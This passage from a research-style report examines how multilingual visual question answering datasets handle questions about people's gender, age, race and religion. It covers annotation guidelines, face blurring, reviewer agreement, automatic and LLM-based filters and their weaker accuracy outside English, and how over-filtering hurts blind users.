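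A more useful rule elsewhere in the checklist bans subjective adjectives such as "beautiful" and "ugly" from the answer options. It would exclude the answer "pretty" from MaXM's Hebrew question about a red-haired girl, a case that MaXM's own sensitivity rules don't clearly cover. Tonja and colleagues include the rule for objectivity, but it also stops writers from asking a model to rate someone's looks.

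Coordinators must also never accept "No answer" or "Not applicable" as an option. This rule keeps writers from padding the list with lazy choices, but it is less helpful for questions about people because it leaves little room for an abstention answer when the picture doesn't make someone's age or gender clear.

Tonja and colleagues list one annotator for each language in their demographics table. If that table is complete, one writer and one coordinator made most of the decisions about what was disrespectful in around 500 questions. Two people from the same country can easily miss the same problems, for example in questions about a minority to which neither belongs.

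### Instructions, flags and counts

| Dataset | Instruction on sensitive content | How a reviewer can record a problem | Removals reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaXM | List of protected attributes, with rules and examples | Separate label | No |
| CVQA | One general sentence | Free-text comment | No |
| SEA-VL photos | "Harmful stereotypes", with one example | Comment, or a vote that also covers photo quality | No number |
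| SEA-VL questions | No specific rule | No flag described | No |
| Afri-MCQA | Short rules on stereotypes and respect | No flag described | No |

MaXM's instructions are by far the most specific. Most of the others rely on the word "stereotype", which can mean different things. *Macaron* (2026), a text-only dataset, tells its writers to prefer everyday knowledge to "tourist facts or internet stereotypes", a phrase that mostly means clichés. A contributor who read CVQA's instruction that way might avoid a famous landmark but see nothing wrong with asking what two women are gossiping about. *MSQA* (2026), also text-only, has a clearer test. Its validators excluded questions that people could see as disrespectful toward "any cultural or ethnic group".

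Writers who understand the instructions before they start can choose a different question or photograph at once, so nobody wastes time translating and checking an item that a reviewer would later delete. However, nobody can count how many bad questions the instructions prevented, because those questions were never written.

The size of the finished dataset doesn't show how many questions coordinators rejected either. Tonja and colleagues aimed for about 500 questions per language and ended up with between 495 and 537. A writer whose question failed could write another, so these totals would be similar whether coordinators rejected five questions or two hundred.

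A builder can at least count the questions that reviewers reject or rewrite, by adding one column to the review form for a short reason such as "religion" or "gender". SEA-VL's validators had a separate question for faces, phone numbers, identity documents and number plates, and the team could have added one for stereotypes. MaXM's reviewers had such a label, but Changpinyo and colleagues didn't publish the counts. Without such counts, there is no good evidence on whether people writing about their own culture produce fewer sensitive questions than software does, or whether a long list of rules works better than a short reminder.

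It is probably best to combine the two approaches. Writers could start with a page of examples for their own language, and reviewers could then use a separate label for anything that still causes concern. The examples should include acceptable questions about religion, or cautious writers may avoid the subject.

### What blurring a face changes

CVQA's contributors had to hide the faces of private individuals, and SEA-VL and Afri-MCQA adopted similar rules. All three exempt public figures. Blurring protects people from being recognized, which matters when contributors use photos of their friends and families. It does little to prevent offensive questions, since a writer can still ask about a blurred person's religion or ethnicity.

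Blurring faces can also remove the evidence a question depends on. Romero and colleagues recommend questions that take several steps, such as asking what colour T-shirt the youngest person in a group is wearing. Viewers can pick out a toddler among three adults by size, but they can't tell from the picture which of four students with blurred faces is the youngest. A contributor who knows the students' ages might write the question without noticing the problem.

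The premise is then true, but the published image does not support it, so a MaXM reviewer would have to flag or reword the question. CVQA's format makes the problem worse because a model has to choose one of four colours and gets full marks for a correct guess.

Gender is probably less affected than age, since clothes, hair and build usually remain visible. But stereotypes about appearance are also strongest for these cues. One of CVQA's Javanese examples asks about a person directing traffic. The contributor translated *wong*, which means "person", as "the man". If the face is blurred, a reviewer has to confirm "man" from the person's clothes and build, and perhaps from an assumption about who does this kind of work. "The person" would have been more accurate and safer.

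None of these projects measured how blurring changes people's judgements of age or gender. An easy test would be to show the original photographs to one group of reviewers and the blurred ones to another, then compare how often each group could confirm a question's premise.

The exemption for public figures allows questions about personal details that are on public record, so the accepted answer isn't a guess from appearance. One example in Afri-MCQA asks who was the youngest in a group, and the answer is Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president. Another asks where the person in the picture was born. A model is supposed to recognise the person and recall the facts, but it could get the same mark on the first question by picking the youngest-looking face.

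Blurring faces can make a reviewer's decision harder to check. Changpinyo and colleagues hid the faces in their printed examples of deleted questions, so readers have less evidence for judging whether the "girl" in the Hebrew question was a woman.

The people who wrote SEA-VL's later questions had an advantage over CVQA's contributors. They worked from photographs that others had submitted under the blurring rule, so they usually had no private knowledge of the age or gender of the people pictured. Dataset builders who use contributors' own photos can add a similar safeguard by giving the blurred version to a reviewer who doesn't know the people in it.

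## How far annotators agree

Under MaXM's rules, "What is the girl holding?" can stay if the reviewer can confirm from the photograph that the person is a girl. Two reviewers may disagree about whether she is, and Changpinyo and colleagues don't report how often their reviewers disagreed. Other projects have had people label gender, age and skin tone in photographs, which gives some idea of what to expect, though their evidence is much better for skin tone than for gender or age.

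### Gender and age

*A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) describes MIAP, a set of Google labels for the people in 100,000 web photographs. For each person, annotators chose "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown", and then an age range. They were warned in the guidelines against relying on a single cue such as jewellery or short hair. They chose "unknown" for the gender of 179,612 of the 454,331 people (39.5%) and for the age of 182,828 (40.2%).

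*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar project at Meta, which labelled about 50,000 people in 32,000 images. Its trained annotators chose "unknown" for the gender of 11% of people and the age of 21%, much less often than MIAP's annotators did. The choice of people probably explains most of the difference. MIAP covers everyone in the picture, including distant figures in a crowd, while FACET covers only people with a recognisable job or activity, such as nurses and guitarists. Captions also tend to mention the most prominent people, so FACET is probably the better guide for VQA.

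Neither team published agreement figures for gender or age. FACET collected three opinions per person only for skin tone, so one annotator apparently labelled each person's other attributes. Its annotators also had to pass a test by matching labels the team had prepared. The test screens out careless workers but also favours people who see photographs as the team does, so any agreement measured afterwards would be partly due to the test.

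The older Google labels that MIAP replaced had separate categories for "woman" and "girl". In one photograph, an annotator confirmed that "girl" applied, but the annotator who then had to outline each girl marked only two of several people of similar age. Schumann, Ricco and colleagues saw such omissions more often with "girl" and "woman" than with "boy" and "man", possibly because English speakers call women of any age girls.

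MIAP's rule for borderline ages was to choose the older category. VQA reviewers could usefully copy this rule and write "woman" for someone who might be 16 or 20. That will sometimes be wrong, but calling a teenager a woman is usually a milder mistake than calling a woman a girl.

### Skin tone

Harvard researcher Ellis Monk created the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) had annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana apply the scale to 1,515 photographs of 19 people. Each image received five ratings per country.

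The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people photographed. A value of 1 means the raters agree perfectly. The correlation within each country was between 0.86 and 0.94. The 19 people photographed covered the whole scale, which makes a high value easier to reach, but agreement was almost as high (0.875 to 0.91) for 86,809 faces from ordinary web photographs.

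Ratings nevertheless differed systematically between countries. The differences were probably small in most cases, since each country's typical rating was on average less than one shade from Monk's own. In a smaller study, five photographers in India and five in the United States disagreed significantly about three images. On the clearest examples, the photographers in India mostly chose shades 3 to 5 and those in the United States 5 to 7. This is weak evidence by itself, because comparing about 36 images could produce one or two such differences by chance.

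High agreement within a country can hide disagreement between countries. If every Indian reviewer chose shade 4 for a photograph and every American chose shade 6, agreement within each group would be perfect. MaXM's rules accept "a dark-skinned person" as a description, and reviewers in different countries could disagree about whom it fits. Separate agreement figures for Hindi and French wouldn't show whether the two teams applied the rules in the same way. To find out, a dataset builder would have to give both teams some of the same photographs, with matching questions in each language.

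Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues recommend at least two raters in each of five regions for difficult images. Collecting ten ratings per question would be expensive for a whole VQA dataset but affordable for a shared sample of 50 or 100 questions.

### Why agreement doesn't establish identity

Observers often agree about a stranger's gender because they rely on the same cues, such as hair, clothes and build. According to *VisoGender* (2023), a test of gender bias in models, annotators' own biases also affect their labels.

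Suppose almost everyone would misjudge the gender of three people in a set of 100 photographs. Ten annotators could agree about all 100 and still be wrong about those three. Adding more annotators wouldn't help, because that corrects individual slips but not shared mistakes.

Monk could supply reference answers for skin tone because his scale describes how someone looks. Only the person in the photograph could supply them for gender identity, and dataset builders rarely know who that person is. Age has a factual answer, but the reviewer has no date of birth to check it against.

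Agreement among annotators is still useful for checking that readers will know which person "What is the woman holding?" refers to, but it does not justify a question that asks for her gender.

### Do people in different countries find the same things offensive?

A reviewer may also have to decide whether a question is insulting, and there is more evidence about how much people disagree on this. In *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive 4,554 English social media comments were. *D3CODE* grouped the countries into eight regions, and at least three people from each region rated every comment.

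Agreement was very low even among annotators from the same region, at 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Between regions it was 0.09 to 0.11. The gap was largest in sub-Saharan Africa, where annotators agreed with each other about 36% more than with everyone else. There was no gap in the group the team calls the Sinosphere. Sharing a region therefore increased agreement a little, but most of the disagreement was between individuals rather than between regions.

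These figures don't predict how often VQA reviewers would disagree, because Davani and colleagues chose many comments that had divided earlier raters. Comparing kinds of comment is more informative. Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation, even more than about comments chosen for being divisive. One comment complained about transgender athletes and students. Most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found it offensive, but most in the other four regions, including Western Europe, did not. A dataset builder who recruited in only one region could have ended up with either label, depending on the region.

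Earlier work, such as the DICES dataset, looked at chatbot conversations. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied images. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and showed them 1,000 AI-generated images with the prompts used to create them. Earlier raters had disagreed about most of these image-prompt pairs. Overall agreement in the new study was 0.24.

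The differences between groups were modest. If a woman and a man rated the same kind of image, the probability that the woman gave the higher harm score was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater, and 0.503, or almost no difference, for the youngest group compared with the oldest. The study did not compare countries.

Small differences can still change what a filter removes. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that one group would probably flag and everyone else would probably pass. Of the 450 images concerning bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the remaining raters passed. Raters trained in safety policy missed many of the bias problems that the wider pool identified, but did better on violent and sexual images.

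*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, covers Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Its prompts combine a picture with a short text, such as a photograph of a clock and a question about whether to give it as a present. Three local raters judged whether a model's reply was safe and, separately, whether it was culturally appropriate. Encouraging someone to give a clock is safe, but it is inappropriate in Chinese-speaking cultures because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral.

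| Raters | Agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh, Singapore | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| India, Pakistan, Taiwan | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| South Korea, English prompts | Above 0.9 |
| South Korea, Korean prompts | About 0.5 |

The greater disagreement among Koreans on the Korean prompts may not be due to language, because different people rated the two sets. An outside company supplied the raters for the English prompts, while members of the research team rated the Korean ones. The table also can't show whether Indians and Koreans agree with each other, since fewer than 1% of the picture-and-text pairs appear in more than one country. Parrish and colleagues mention an earlier dataset, Multi3Hate, that used matching memes in five languages, and its annotators' judgements of hate speech differed substantially between cultures.

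Annotators sometimes disagree because some of them don't know the stereotype involved. In *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) asked 83 people from 15 countries how well known various national stereotypes were in their region. Negative traits were almost three times as common among the most disputed stereotypes as among the rest. The study measured recognition rather than offence, but a reviewer who doesn't know a stereotype is unlikely to flag a question that relies on it.

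None of these studies tested anything as mild as calling a woman "the girl". But they suggest that reviewers will disagree most about questions that mention a social group, which are the questions this kind of filtering targets.

### Combining several reviewers' decisions

A dataset builder with several reviewers needs a rule for disagreements. The simplest is to delete a question if anyone flags it. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of good questions, and their mistakes are independent. The rule then keeps 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of good questions and deletes the other 19%.

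The rule catches more sensitive questions. If each reviewer misses 30% of them, both miss the same question only 9% of the time. The table compares the rules using the same invented error rates.

| Rule | Good questions deleted | Sensitive questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 30% |
| Two reviewers, either can delete | 19% | 9% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to delete | 1% | 51% |
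| Three reviewers, any can delete | 27.1% | 2.7% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 2.8% | 21.6% |

Sensitive questions are usually a small minority, so reviewers can delete more good questions than sensitive ones even when they delete a much smaller percentage of the good ones. In a set of 1,000 questions with 50 sensitive ones, deleting every question that either of two reviewers flags would remove about 180 good questions and 45 sensitive ones, so four out of five deletions would be mistakes. Deleting only those flagged by at least two of three reviewers would remove about 27 good questions and 39 sensitive ones.

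Real reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent. If both reviewers wrongly rejected the same questions, deleting every question that either reviewer flagged would lose only 10% of the good questions. A majority of three would also lose 10% if all three made the same mistakes, so most of its advantage would disappear. Reviewers with similar backgrounds may also miss the same sensitive questions, in which case a larger panel gives less protection than the table shows.

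Majority voting can also overrule the only reviewer who understands the problem. In SEA-VL, one validator recognised a school gang fight and the others didn't, so the scoring could have overruled that validator.

A better rule is to review any flagged question again instead of deleting it. Gustafson and colleagues used a similar rule in FACET, sending an image back to an earlier stage for new labels if any of the three skin-tone annotators disagreed with a person's job label or the box drawn around them. For VQA, the reviewers could discuss each flagged question and try to reword it. In the example of 1,000 questions, they would discuss about 226. If they saved three quarters of the good questions among these, the number of good questions lost would fall from 180 to 45.

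When reviewers discuss a disagreement, the most senior or confident person may win. Reviewers should record their decisions before they talk, so that the original disagreement isn't lost.

### A benchmark that accepted a third of its images

*From Individuals to Interactions* (Xu and Wang, 2025) used the strict rule to build a benchmark for gender bias. The team generated pictures of a man and a woman together, and two annotators, one of each gender, checked every picture that had passed an automatic screen. The team discarded a picture without discussion if either annotator objected, and accepted 33.8% of the pictures.

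The team did not keep each annotator's decisions, so, as Xu and Wang acknowledge, nobody can calculate how often the two agreed. The acceptance rate fits very different possibilities:

| What may have happened | Each annotator accepted | Both accepted | Both rejected | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They always agreed | 33.8% | 33.8% | 66.2% | 100% |
| They decided independently | 58.1% | 33.8% | 17.5% | 51.3% |
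| They never rejected the same picture | 66.9% | 33.8% | 0% | 33.8% |

(The last two rows assume that both annotators were equally strict.) In the first case, the annotators shared a clear standard. In the second, they agreed no more often than they would by chance, and most of the discarded pictures had one vote in their favour.

The 33.8% doesn't show how common stereotypes were either, because annotators also rejected pictures for blur, distorted bodies and extra people, and the team didn't count the rejections for each reason.

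The strict rule was still defensible here because software can easily generate another picture, and the team repeated the process until it had five for each scenario. A question that a native speaker wrote about a local photograph is harder to replace.

Xu and Wang did report agreement for another part of the same project, in which four people labelled 100 generated stories for things like which character had the higher status. Their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.68 and 0.71. A similar check on a few hundred pictures would have required little more than saving the annotators' answers.

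### What a builder should record

The most important record to keep is each reviewer's first decision on each question, stored under a code number instead of a name. "Unsure" should be a separate answer. In the study by Davani and colleagues, women and people over 50 were more likely to say that they didn't understand a comment, so discarding those replies removes a larger share of their answers.

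Each flag also needs a reason. Xu and Wang's checklist is a good model, because it gives a specific ground for rejection under each of nine headings. For questions about people, a short list would be enough:

- asks for a protected attribute
- makes a false assumption about a person
- makes an assumption that the picture doesn't settle
- uses a racial or ethnic term
- demeans someone or rates their looks
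- other, with a comment

The record should then show whether the question was kept, reworded or deleted. With these details, someone who disagrees with one rule can reverse its effects without reviewing the whole dataset again.

Builders should report agreement separately for each language, along with the number of flags. Percentage agreement is misleading when flags are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 300 questions and flag ten each, with only two in common. They agree on 284 questions, or 95%, but on only two of the 18 that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is just 0.17.

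Flags are easier to interpret with some information about the reviewers. *Data Cards* (2022) proposes a standard format for describing datasets, and its entry for MIAP lists the paid annotators as based in India. Readers can then at least ask whether annotators elsewhere would have made the same choices. Reviewers' religion can also matter when the task includes judging religious insensitivity. In the Pluralis project, all eight raters in the Hindi and Tamil groups in India were Hindu.

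But collecting such details can put people at risk. Davani and colleagues point out that asking whether someone is non-binary isn't safe in many countries, so they based their recruitment quotas on men and women only and made other answers optional. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues recorded only each annotator's region, to protect privacy. Small teams need particular care because a list of four reviewers' ages, religions and home cities could identify them even without names. A builder with a team that size could publish the country and language, make every other question voluntary, and release the answers only as totals across several languages.

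## Automatic screening and its errors

Reviewers can read every question in a small test set like MaXM, but a dataset the size of VQA 2.0 needs software for at least the first pass. Dataset builders can choose among four kinds of filter.

| Filter | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Text | Match or no match | Flags harmless questions that contain a listed word |
| Answerability or false-premise classifier | Image and question | Probability that the image answers the question or fits its premise | Passes "What race is the boy?" if the picture shows a boy |
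| Toxicity classifier | Text | Score, usually from 0 to 1 | Passes polite questions |
| Language model with written rules | Rules, question and answer, ideally with the image | Label, often with a reason | Makes more mistakes outside English |

### Word lists

A word list takes very little compute to run, and anyone can see why it flagged a question, but it doesn't account for context. Deleting every question with a gendered word would remove at least 14.7% of VQA 2.0, including harmless questions like "What is the woman holding?"

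Words about race have more than one meaning, so a search for "race" also finds horse races. In *Who's in and who's out?*, an audit of image captions from the web, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) found that "black" and "white" overwhelmingly described clothes, so they dropped both words from their analysis.

Lists also have gaps. The list that Hirota and colleagues used to count gendered questions includes "queen" but not "king". This omission hardly affects a count, but a filter with the same list would miss "What is the king wearing?" Other languages need much longer lists. A French list would have to include *la* to catch *la cycliste*, and it would then flag a large share of all French questions.

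### Answerability and false premises

Training an answerability classifier requires pairs of images and questions, each labelled for whether the image answers the question. The "Unanswerable" replies in VizWiz could supply some of these labels. False-premise examples are easy to make, for instance by pairing "What is the girl holding?" with a photograph of an empty street. Hirota and colleagues, who suggested using this kind of classifier for a first pass, warned that its performance "is not guaranteed".

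The classifier should catch many questions that invite stereotyped guesses, such as what two women are talking about. It would not reject "What race is the boy in the photo?" for a false premise if the photo shows a boy. Whether it rejects the question as unanswerable depends on its training labels. If annotators all wrote "white" for similar pictures, the labels would probably mark such questions as answerable.

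People who check answerability can miss these questions too. Despite its answerability vote, Visual7W still has 74 questions that contain "race" or "ethnicity".

A classifier trained on mismatched photographs will probably also fail to flag a question that calls a grown woman a "girl", because the mismatches it learned from are much more obvious, such as a question about a girl paired with a photograph of an empty street. To catch this error, the builder would need harder training examples, such as the same photograph with "woman" changed to "girl" in the question.

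### Toxicity scores

Toxicity classifiers learn from text that people have labelled as abusive. One of them, Toxic-BERT, learned from online comments to detect abuse such as threats, obscenity and hatred of a group. "What race is the boy in the photo?" is polite and contains none of this, so it should get a low score.

Google's safety tests of PaliGemma, a small model that answers questions about images, have the same limitation. According to the model's *Model page*, Google had it caption photographs from FairFace, a dataset of faces, and scored the captions for toxicity with the Perspective API. At most 0.09% of captions were rated toxic for any group by perceived gender, ethnicity or age. A caption that politely guessed someone's ethnicity would also have passed, so the result gives little information about how often the model makes such guesses.

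Lowering the cut-off is a poor remedy because a builder would probably lose a great many harmless questions before catching the one about the boy. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) applied Perspective scores to C4, a large collection of English web pages. Removing every page that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the collection, a cut-off of 0.1 left 57%, and a cut-off of 0.05 left 22%.

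### Language models that read the rules

A language model is the only one of the four that could apply distinctions like MaXM's, such as the one between asking for someone's gender and using it to refer to them. The builder puts the rules, some examples, and the question and answer in the prompt, and asks for a label with a reason. The model also needs the image to check whether a word like "girl" is correct.

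The closest tests use only text and apply different rules. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 language settings, then generated requests that broke them, first in plain language and then in professional or bureaucratic language. The second set is more useful for comparison here because its wording also looks harmless.

| Model | Given the rule? | Plain violations caught | Professional-sounding violations caught | Harmless plain requests flagged |
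|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-moderation | No | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | No | 44% | 4% | 6% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | No | 67% | 21% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Yes | 94% | 72% | 27% |
| BabelGuard-7B | Yes | 99% | 97% | 6% |

The first three models sort text into fixed categories of harm, and nearly all of them failed on professionally worded text. Written rules appear to help a great deal. Zhao and colleagues trained BabelGuard on data from the same project, which inflates its results. The results for gpt-oss-safeguard better indicate what a builder could expect.

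Even its results may overstate how well it would filter a VQA dataset. The team gave it the one rule that applied to each request, whereas a VQA filter would have to check each question against a list of rules. Five other language models supplied the correct labels, and the team discarded any request on which fewer than four of them agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. Human annotators agreed with the remaining labels 81.6% of the time.

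### Performance outside English

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested how well models detect whether an assistant has broken any of several rules supplied with a conversation. The conversations were in English and ten African languages. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of violations a model detects with the share of its flags that are correct.

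| Model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Everything in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

The last three use fixed categories, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test of specific rules. But the models that could follow rules also did much worse outside English. A builder who tested a filter only on English questions would greatly overestimate its accuracy in Hausa or Zulu.

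Of the ten models that could follow rules, eight did better when the rules stayed in English, perhaps partly because the translations were poor. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and in Igbo the average translation quality was 43 out of 100 for the rules and 92 for the conversations. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded the worst translations, but rules written by native speakers might still have worked better. For a Hindi dataset, a sensible starting point would be English rules with Hindi examples written by Hindi speakers.

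Results also varied between African languages. With everything translated, models misclassified 24% of cases in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja, although Nyanja had only 39 test entries.

Better-resourced languages have problems too. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reviews several multilingual tests and concludes that safeguards often get worse outside English. It also suggests that some failures occur only with particular prompts in particular languages, so a builder couldn't fix them by adjusting one cut-off for the whole language.

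Zhao and colleagues compared existing classifiers on six older multilingual safety benchmarks. The best averaged 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and OpenAI's omni-moderation averaged 0.57. A newer and very small classifier, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), scored 0.86 on a multilingual test. Its developers explain that a model may understand a language well and still misjudge what is safe, because its training never covered the distinction between safe and unsafe content in that language.

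They report false alarms and missed harm separately for this reason. A VQA builder should do the same, since two languages can have similar F1 scores when the filter deletes too much in one and too little in the other.

### Filters on multilingual training data

Maya, an open model that answers questions about images in eight languages, was trained on a translated version of LLaVA's English training data. The English original has 558,000 image-caption pairs. Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Maya, filtered this original and describe how in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*.

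1. LlavaGuard, a model that checks images for unsafe content, flagged 7,600 images.
2. Command R+, a language model, read LlavaGuard's explanations and confirmed 7,111 of them.
3. Toxic-BERT flagged 892 captions with more than 80% confidence.

The two lists shared 472 pairs, so the team removed 7,531 in total, or 1.3% of the data. They left human review of the results to future work, so nobody knows how many removals were mistaken.

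LlavaGuard's nine categories include hate, violence, nudity and weapons, but not guesses about identity. A caption that wrongly called a woman a girl would pass all three steps. The Maya team translated each English caption into seven other languages, so the error could then spread. In *Behind Maya*, Alam, Kanjula and colleagues (2025) report that the multilingual dataset has 4.4 million samples and acknowledge that some harmful content may remain. The Toxic-BERT check covered only the English captions, so it could not catch anything offensive added in translation.

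PaliGemma's training data includes WebLI, a huge collection of web images with text. Google lists filters for pornographic images, unsafe text, toxic text and personal information such as social security numbers, but doesn't say how much they removed. The Hugging Face model card for PaliGemma's successor, *paligemma2 10b mix 448*, lists the same filters. According to the WebLI datasheet in *PaLI* (2022), the data probably still includes offensive material.

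Google lists those filters only for WebLI. PaliGemma was also trained on questions that software had generated from English captions, much like MaXM's. Google machine-translated these questions into 34 more languages. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *PaliGemma* that the model was trained both to answer the questions and to write them. Neither they nor Google describes checking these questions for protected attributes. The questions most like those that MaXM's reviewers deleted may therefore have been screened the least.

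*Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual language model whose developers trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of web documents in each. This fixed share doesn't account for differences in how much toxic text each language has. If 1% of a language's documents were toxic, at least four fifths of the removed documents would be non-toxic, and if 10% were toxic, at least half of the toxic documents would stay. A fixed share would work badly for MaXM, since its Hindi part has far more "who" questions than its Romanian part.

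### When most flags are wrong

A filter can be right about most questions and wrong about most of those it flags. Take an illustrative set of 10,000 questions, of which 1%, or 100, are sensitive. The filter catches 90% of the sensitive questions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- sensitive questions flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- good questions flagged: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495
- total flagged: 585

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. Deleting everything flagged would remove more than five good questions for every sensitive one.

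When sensitive questions are rarer, a smaller share of the filter's flags are correct. Questions that name race or ethnicity make up 0.12% of VQA 2.0, which would be 12 in a set of 10,000. The same filter would catch about 11 of them and wrongly flag about 499 other questions, so about 2% of its flags would be correct.

The 5% false-alarm rate may be too low. In the *BabelSafe* test, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 27% of harmless plain requests. However, those requests closely resembled harmful ones, whereas most VQA questions are about things like umbrellas and buses.

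Sending flagged questions to a person changes the result considerably. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of sensitive questions and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. These are the invented rates from the earlier example of combining reviewers' decisions.

| Method | Good questions lost | Sensitive questions left | Questions each person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything the filter flags | 495 | 10 | 0 |
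| One reviewer decides on flagged questions | About 50 | 37 | 585 |
| Two reviewers, either can delete | About 94 | 18 | 585 |
| One reviewer reads everything, no filter | 990 | 30 | 10,000 |

Automatic deletion leaves the fewest sensitive questions in the set, but it also removes many good ones. Having two people review the flagged questions saves about 400 good questions and leaves in eight more sensitive ones. Reviewers could save still more by rewording questions. The actual benefit of review would be smaller if questions that confuse the software also confuse people.

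Human review also makes it reasonable to use a more sensitive filter. If a lower cut-off caught 98% of sensitive questions and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest, a reviewer would have to read 1,583 questions, less than a sixth of the set. Each false alarm would take the reviewer a few seconds to read, and the question would stay in the dataset.

Reviewers who see only the flagged questions can't discover what the filter missed. In the original example, 10 sensitive questions remain among 9,415 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 500 would probably contain at most one of them. A more practical test is to mix in a few hundred questions already known to be sensitive, in every language, and count how many the filter catches.

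### Whose data the filters remove

Automatic screening produces more false alarms on some topics than on others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) audited C4, a web text dataset whose builders had deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The audit sorted the removed pages by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

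The audit also used a statistical model to estimate each page's variety of English. The word list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified many web pages, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

Of the identity terms tested, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to get a page removed. In a hand-checked sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The filter correctly removed most of the sampled pages, but it also discarded discussions of topics such as same-sex marriage.

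Image-text filters can have similar effects even when nobody designed them to remove sensitive content. Hong and colleagues studied a filter that uses CLIP to measure how well a caption matches its image and keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words.

In about 11,000 images that each showed one face, face-analysis software labelled 42.1% more people male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Images labelled as showing girls and very young women passed the filter more often than those of males the same age, but images of older women passed less often than those of older men.

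Pass rates by race followed a less familiar pattern. The team estimated that images of Asian people passed least often, followed by those of White, Latino and Black people. Language made a larger difference. English captions passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% overall, and most of the next-highest rates were for Western European languages. This gap is unsurprising because CLIP learned mainly from English, but it makes the filter a bad choice for multilingual data.

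These gender and race labels are guesses by software, and the comparison doesn't show that identity caused the differences. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions. Whatever the reason, models would be trained on fewer examples of some groups after filtering.

Neither audit covered VQA questions, but a builder can run the same check with little effort. Before deleting anything, the builder can compare how often the filter flags questions about women and men, questions in each language, and questions containing words such as "hijab", "wheelchair" or "gay". Reviewers can use large differences to decide which flags to read first, but a large difference doesn't prove that the filter is wrong, since some subjects attract more bad questions.

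## What over-filtering removes, and the alternatives to deletion

Over-filtering means removing legitimate and useful questions along with harmful ones. The losses are uneven because automatic filters flag some subjects more readily than others. Blind people may lose the most, since many want to know what the people around them look like.

### What blind people want to know about other people

*It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 25 people who use screen readers, software that reads out what is on a screen. All were people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Nineteen said others had got their race or gender wrong, and 13 of those said it had affected them badly.

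The participants still wanted to know more about other people's appearance than image descriptions usually tell them. Nineteen wanted this information when a conversation was about identity. About half wanted it to judge who appears in films and advertising, or to find people like themselves in a group. One woman learned that a colleague was Black only when the colleague mentioned being paid less than a man. The woman said she might have talked to her colleague about such things earlier if she had known.

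When the person writing a description can't ask the person in the photograph, 24 of the 25 participants preferred visible details to identity labels. For example, a description can mention skin tone and hairstyle instead of guessing race, and clothes instead of guessing gender. Two participants disagreed with this careful wording. They thought that if sighted people make assumptions about someone's identity, a blind person should hear those assumptions too.

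The team recruited through activist groups, so its participants had probably thought about these questions more than most blind people. But *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) draws on other studies with similar findings. It reports that blind and low-vision users want to know people's gender, race and physical appearance on social networks, and that what they want elsewhere depends on the setting.

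This is good evidence for testing how well models describe people, but much weaker evidence for keeping "What gender is the rider?" with "male" as the only accepted answer, since most of these users would rather hear about the rider's clothes. A filter that also removes "What is he wearing?" would harm them more than one that removes only the gender question.

### How AI descriptions changed their habits

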